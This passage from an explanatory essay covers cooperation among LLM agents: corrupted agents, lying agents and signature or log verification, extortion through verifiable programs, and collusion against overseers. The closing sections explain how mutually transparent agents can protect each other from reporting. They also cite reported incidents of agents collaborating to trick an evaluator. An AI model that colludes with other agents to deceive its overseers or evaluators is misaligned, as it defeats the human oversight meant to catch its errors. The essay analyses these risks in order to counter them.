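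The researchers secretly designated some agents as corrupted. The software switched each corrupted agent's choice from stag to hares, or from hares to stag, and had the model write a new reason to match. The other agents saw only the altered version. The table gives the results for groups of five in which three hunters were enough to catch the stag.

| Corrupted agents | Hunts that succeeded | Hunts that would have succeeded on the agents' original choices |
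|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 12% | 78% |

Most of the collapse comes directly from the reversed choices. If all five agents choose the stag and the software reverses three of those choices, only two stag hunters are left and the hunt fails, however much the agents trust each other. Honest agents also became less willing to hunt the stag as corruption increased, but that change was much smaller. In groups of five with three corrupted agents, the honest ones earned 1.70 per turn, less than the 2 they could have earned by always hunting hares.

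Liu and colleagues changed the agents' actions as well as their reports, so the two still matched. An agent that publicly reported hunting hares counted as a hare hunter. The experiment therefore resembles one in which an attacker controls some of the agents, and an honest agent that followed the reports was reacting to real behaviour. The honest agent's prompt also told it to help the group coordinate. The researchers leave for future work a test of forgery, where only the reports are falsified.

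The results suggest that forged reports would influence these models. An honest agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag when all earlier reports were "stag" than when none were, though this is a correlation. A rule that weighted all reports equally predicted 83% of honest agents' choices. Giving more weight to agents whose past reports had matched the group's result raised this only to 85%, so there is little sign that the models tracked which agents were reliable.

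### What a signature proves

Digital signatures prevent forgery as long as agents keep their signing keys secret. Another method, which needs no keys, is to send a message by several routes and compare the copies. *MIRROR* (2026) adapts this method to language-model agents to catch intermediaries that alter messages. The method works only if the routes are independent, and it offers no protection if the sender is compromised.

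Neither method would stop the broker, whose identity and motives are public. Neither helps if an authentic sender lies, as many models do when they break their promises. Ghosh (2026) points out in *PCM* that a lying agent can sign its lie with its own key.

A valid credential can make a lie more effective by making models readier to act on it. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models claims such as "this expense has been approved" and let them decide whether to request a payment or another protected action. When the claim was false, an authenticated sender with delegated authority made Claude 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to request the action, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points. The increases were similar for true claims, but the models saw the same text in both cases and could not tell which claims were true. In a later test, proof of identity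 without delegated authority had no such effect. Claude's request rate stayed at 0% and Llama's at 98%, while Nemotron's fell from 50% to 0%.

Zhu and colleagues also studied rules that require several signatures. If an action needs two of three independent signers, an adversary must compromise two of them to authorise it. The signers must be independent, because *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, points out that a single adversary can operate under many identities. Agents may also fail to enforce the rule. Given invalid authorisations, Nemotron and Llama still requested the action in more than half of trials, but the software that controlled the action checked the signatures itself and blocked every request. A van platform should likewise check permissions itself instead of relying on the booking agents to do so.

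Evidence from someone other than the sender can expose a lie that a signature can't. In Ghosh's protocol, a service outside the agent's control logs the agent's actions, and the agent cannot edit the log. When the agent makes a claim, it attaches the relevant records. The receiver then classes the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts the agent's own word as proof.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, including 712 lies. Agent2Agent, Google's standard for messages between agents, does not check whether claims are true, and a receiver using it alone accepted all 712 lies. Simulated versions of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712, while Ghosh's protocol accepted 10. Each of those 10 cited a real event that a later event had undone, such as a software test that passed before someone changed the code. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, so an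 attacker looking for new weaknesses might succeed more often.

For the booking agents, the protocol's stated limits matter more than its score. B could prove that it booked day by day on Monday, but not that it has made no block booking, because senders choose which records to disclose. Nor could it prove what it intends to do tonight. It could also prove that it cancelled a standby contract and then sign another. The statements that would most reassure a rival are about what B hasn't done, what it is doing now and what it will do, and a log of past events can't establish any of these by itself. Verifying them would take an inspector with access to all the bookings, or a platform that enforces B's promise.

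### Credible promises and credible threats

Exchanging readable programs made peace possible because each agent could prove exactly what it would do, but A can use the same ability for extortion. If both agents have c = 5, A might threaten to block-book unless B pays it 4. Without readable code, this threat is empty, because A would lose 4.9 by carrying it out if B refused to pay but stayed peaceful. But A can submit a readable program that carries out the threat automatically.

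| A's program | B's response | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain if B refrains, otherwise escalate | Refrain | 0 | 0 |
| Refrain if B refrains and pays 4, otherwise escalate | Refrain and pay | 4 | −4 |
| Refrain if B refrains and pays 4, otherwise escalate | Refuse and escalate | −5 | −5 |

B's best response to the second program is to pay. Both programs work because B can confirm that A will do what its code says, and a technology that provides this assurance makes threats credible as well as promises. Tennenholtz's theorem covers the extortionate outcome as well as the peaceful one, because B can guarantee itself only −5 and gets −4 by paying. Lin and colleagues cite a similar 2023 result by Kovařík and colleagues on agents that can simulate one another. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave agents worse off by enabling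 new threats.

The order of moves largely determines who wins. If B submits DupocBot first, A gains nothing from making demands, because DupocBot never pays, and it escalates against any program that would attack it. So A does best to submit a peaceful program. But if B waits to read A's program before choosing its own, B has to pay or fight. If both commit at the same time, A to its demand and B to refusing, each loses 5.

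Threats may be harder to make credible than promises, according to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. Proving what a complex agent will do often takes effort from both sides. A trading partner has a reason to make that effort, but the target of a threat may refuse to look at the evidence. Human law has a similar asymmetry, since courts enforce sales contracts but not ransom demands. A shared verification service such as the van platform could adopt the same policy by refusing to run any program that makes restraint conditional on payment.

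The post's exception is simple automatic devices, which a target can understand quickly. They work well for destructive threats but can't represent complicated trade agreements. An agent that refuses to read any of its rival's code also misses the peaceful programs.

Training agents to resist bluffs doesn't protect them from extortionists that can prove they will carry out a threat. In one test prompt from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), for example, the model must never give in to threats that aren't credible but must always give in to highly effective ones. Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage. The agent treats a threat to something its owner can lose without much harm as seriously as a threat to the owner's real interests, in the hope that extortionists will target the less harmful option. Little is then lost if a threat is carried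 out, though the agent may still give in to the demand.

### Cooperation against the overseer

Peace between two agents benefits both retailers, but other people may want the agents not to cooperate. The van platform might ask each agent to report any rule-breaking by the other. Developers plan to supervise advanced AI in a similar way. In debate, for instance, one system challenges another's claims so that a human judge can spot mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues warn that agents could defeat such arrangements by colluding.

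Suppose both booking agents have broken a rule. If neither reports the other, each gets 2, and if both report, each gets 0. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which reporting is defection, and the platform wants both agents to defect. But if the agents can verify each other's programs, each can stay silent on condition that the other does, so they can protect each other through the same mechanism that lets two dominant hawks keep the peace.

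A bigger reward for the only agent to report wouldn't help. Under full transparency, an agent that switches to reporting gets reported in return, so it ends up with 0 and never collects the reward. The platform would have to give each agent more than 2 when both report, or make silence less profitable. If it fines each agent 5 whenever it discovers a pact, the agents prefer to report once the chance of discovery exceeds 40%.

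Duclaux and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents collaborated to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, apparently against their own interests. The agents may have shared a goal, so the incidents don't show that they inspected one another and made a bargain. Overseers may also find such cooperation hard to notice. *SoK* observes that agents can collude in ordinary language, whereas older trading algorithms needed explicit mechanisms to coordinate.

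### Limiting transparency or sharing it

Duclaux and colleagues suggest treating what agents can learn about each other as a design choice. If each agent can change its program undetectably, an agreement to collude breaks down, as peace between two dominant hawks did. Limits on what agents can learn might have to be strict, since cooperation in their experiments appeared abruptly once transparency passed a threshold. Even knowing that another agent runs on the same model could be enough for some agents to cooperate.

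But the same restriction prevents cooperation that people want, including the peace between the booking agents that readable programs make possible. Applying one rule to all agents would therefore be a mistake. Agents that check each other's work have little need to read each other's code, but the need is strong for agents that could damage each other's owners. An operator could use separate agents for the two jobs, or assign checkers at random and hide their identities. However, agents may carry what they learn in one job into the other.

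Letting overseers see the same evidence as the agents preserves more of the benefits. If the van platform can read both programs, it can approve "refrain if the other refrains" and reject "stay silent if the other stays silent". This works for short programs, but an overseer may not understand everything that one neural network can detect in another. The overseer also has to act on what it finds, and each retailer has to trust it with information that a rival could exploit. Where overseers understand less than the agents, they may have to limit what the agents can learn about each other and accept some loss of cooperation.
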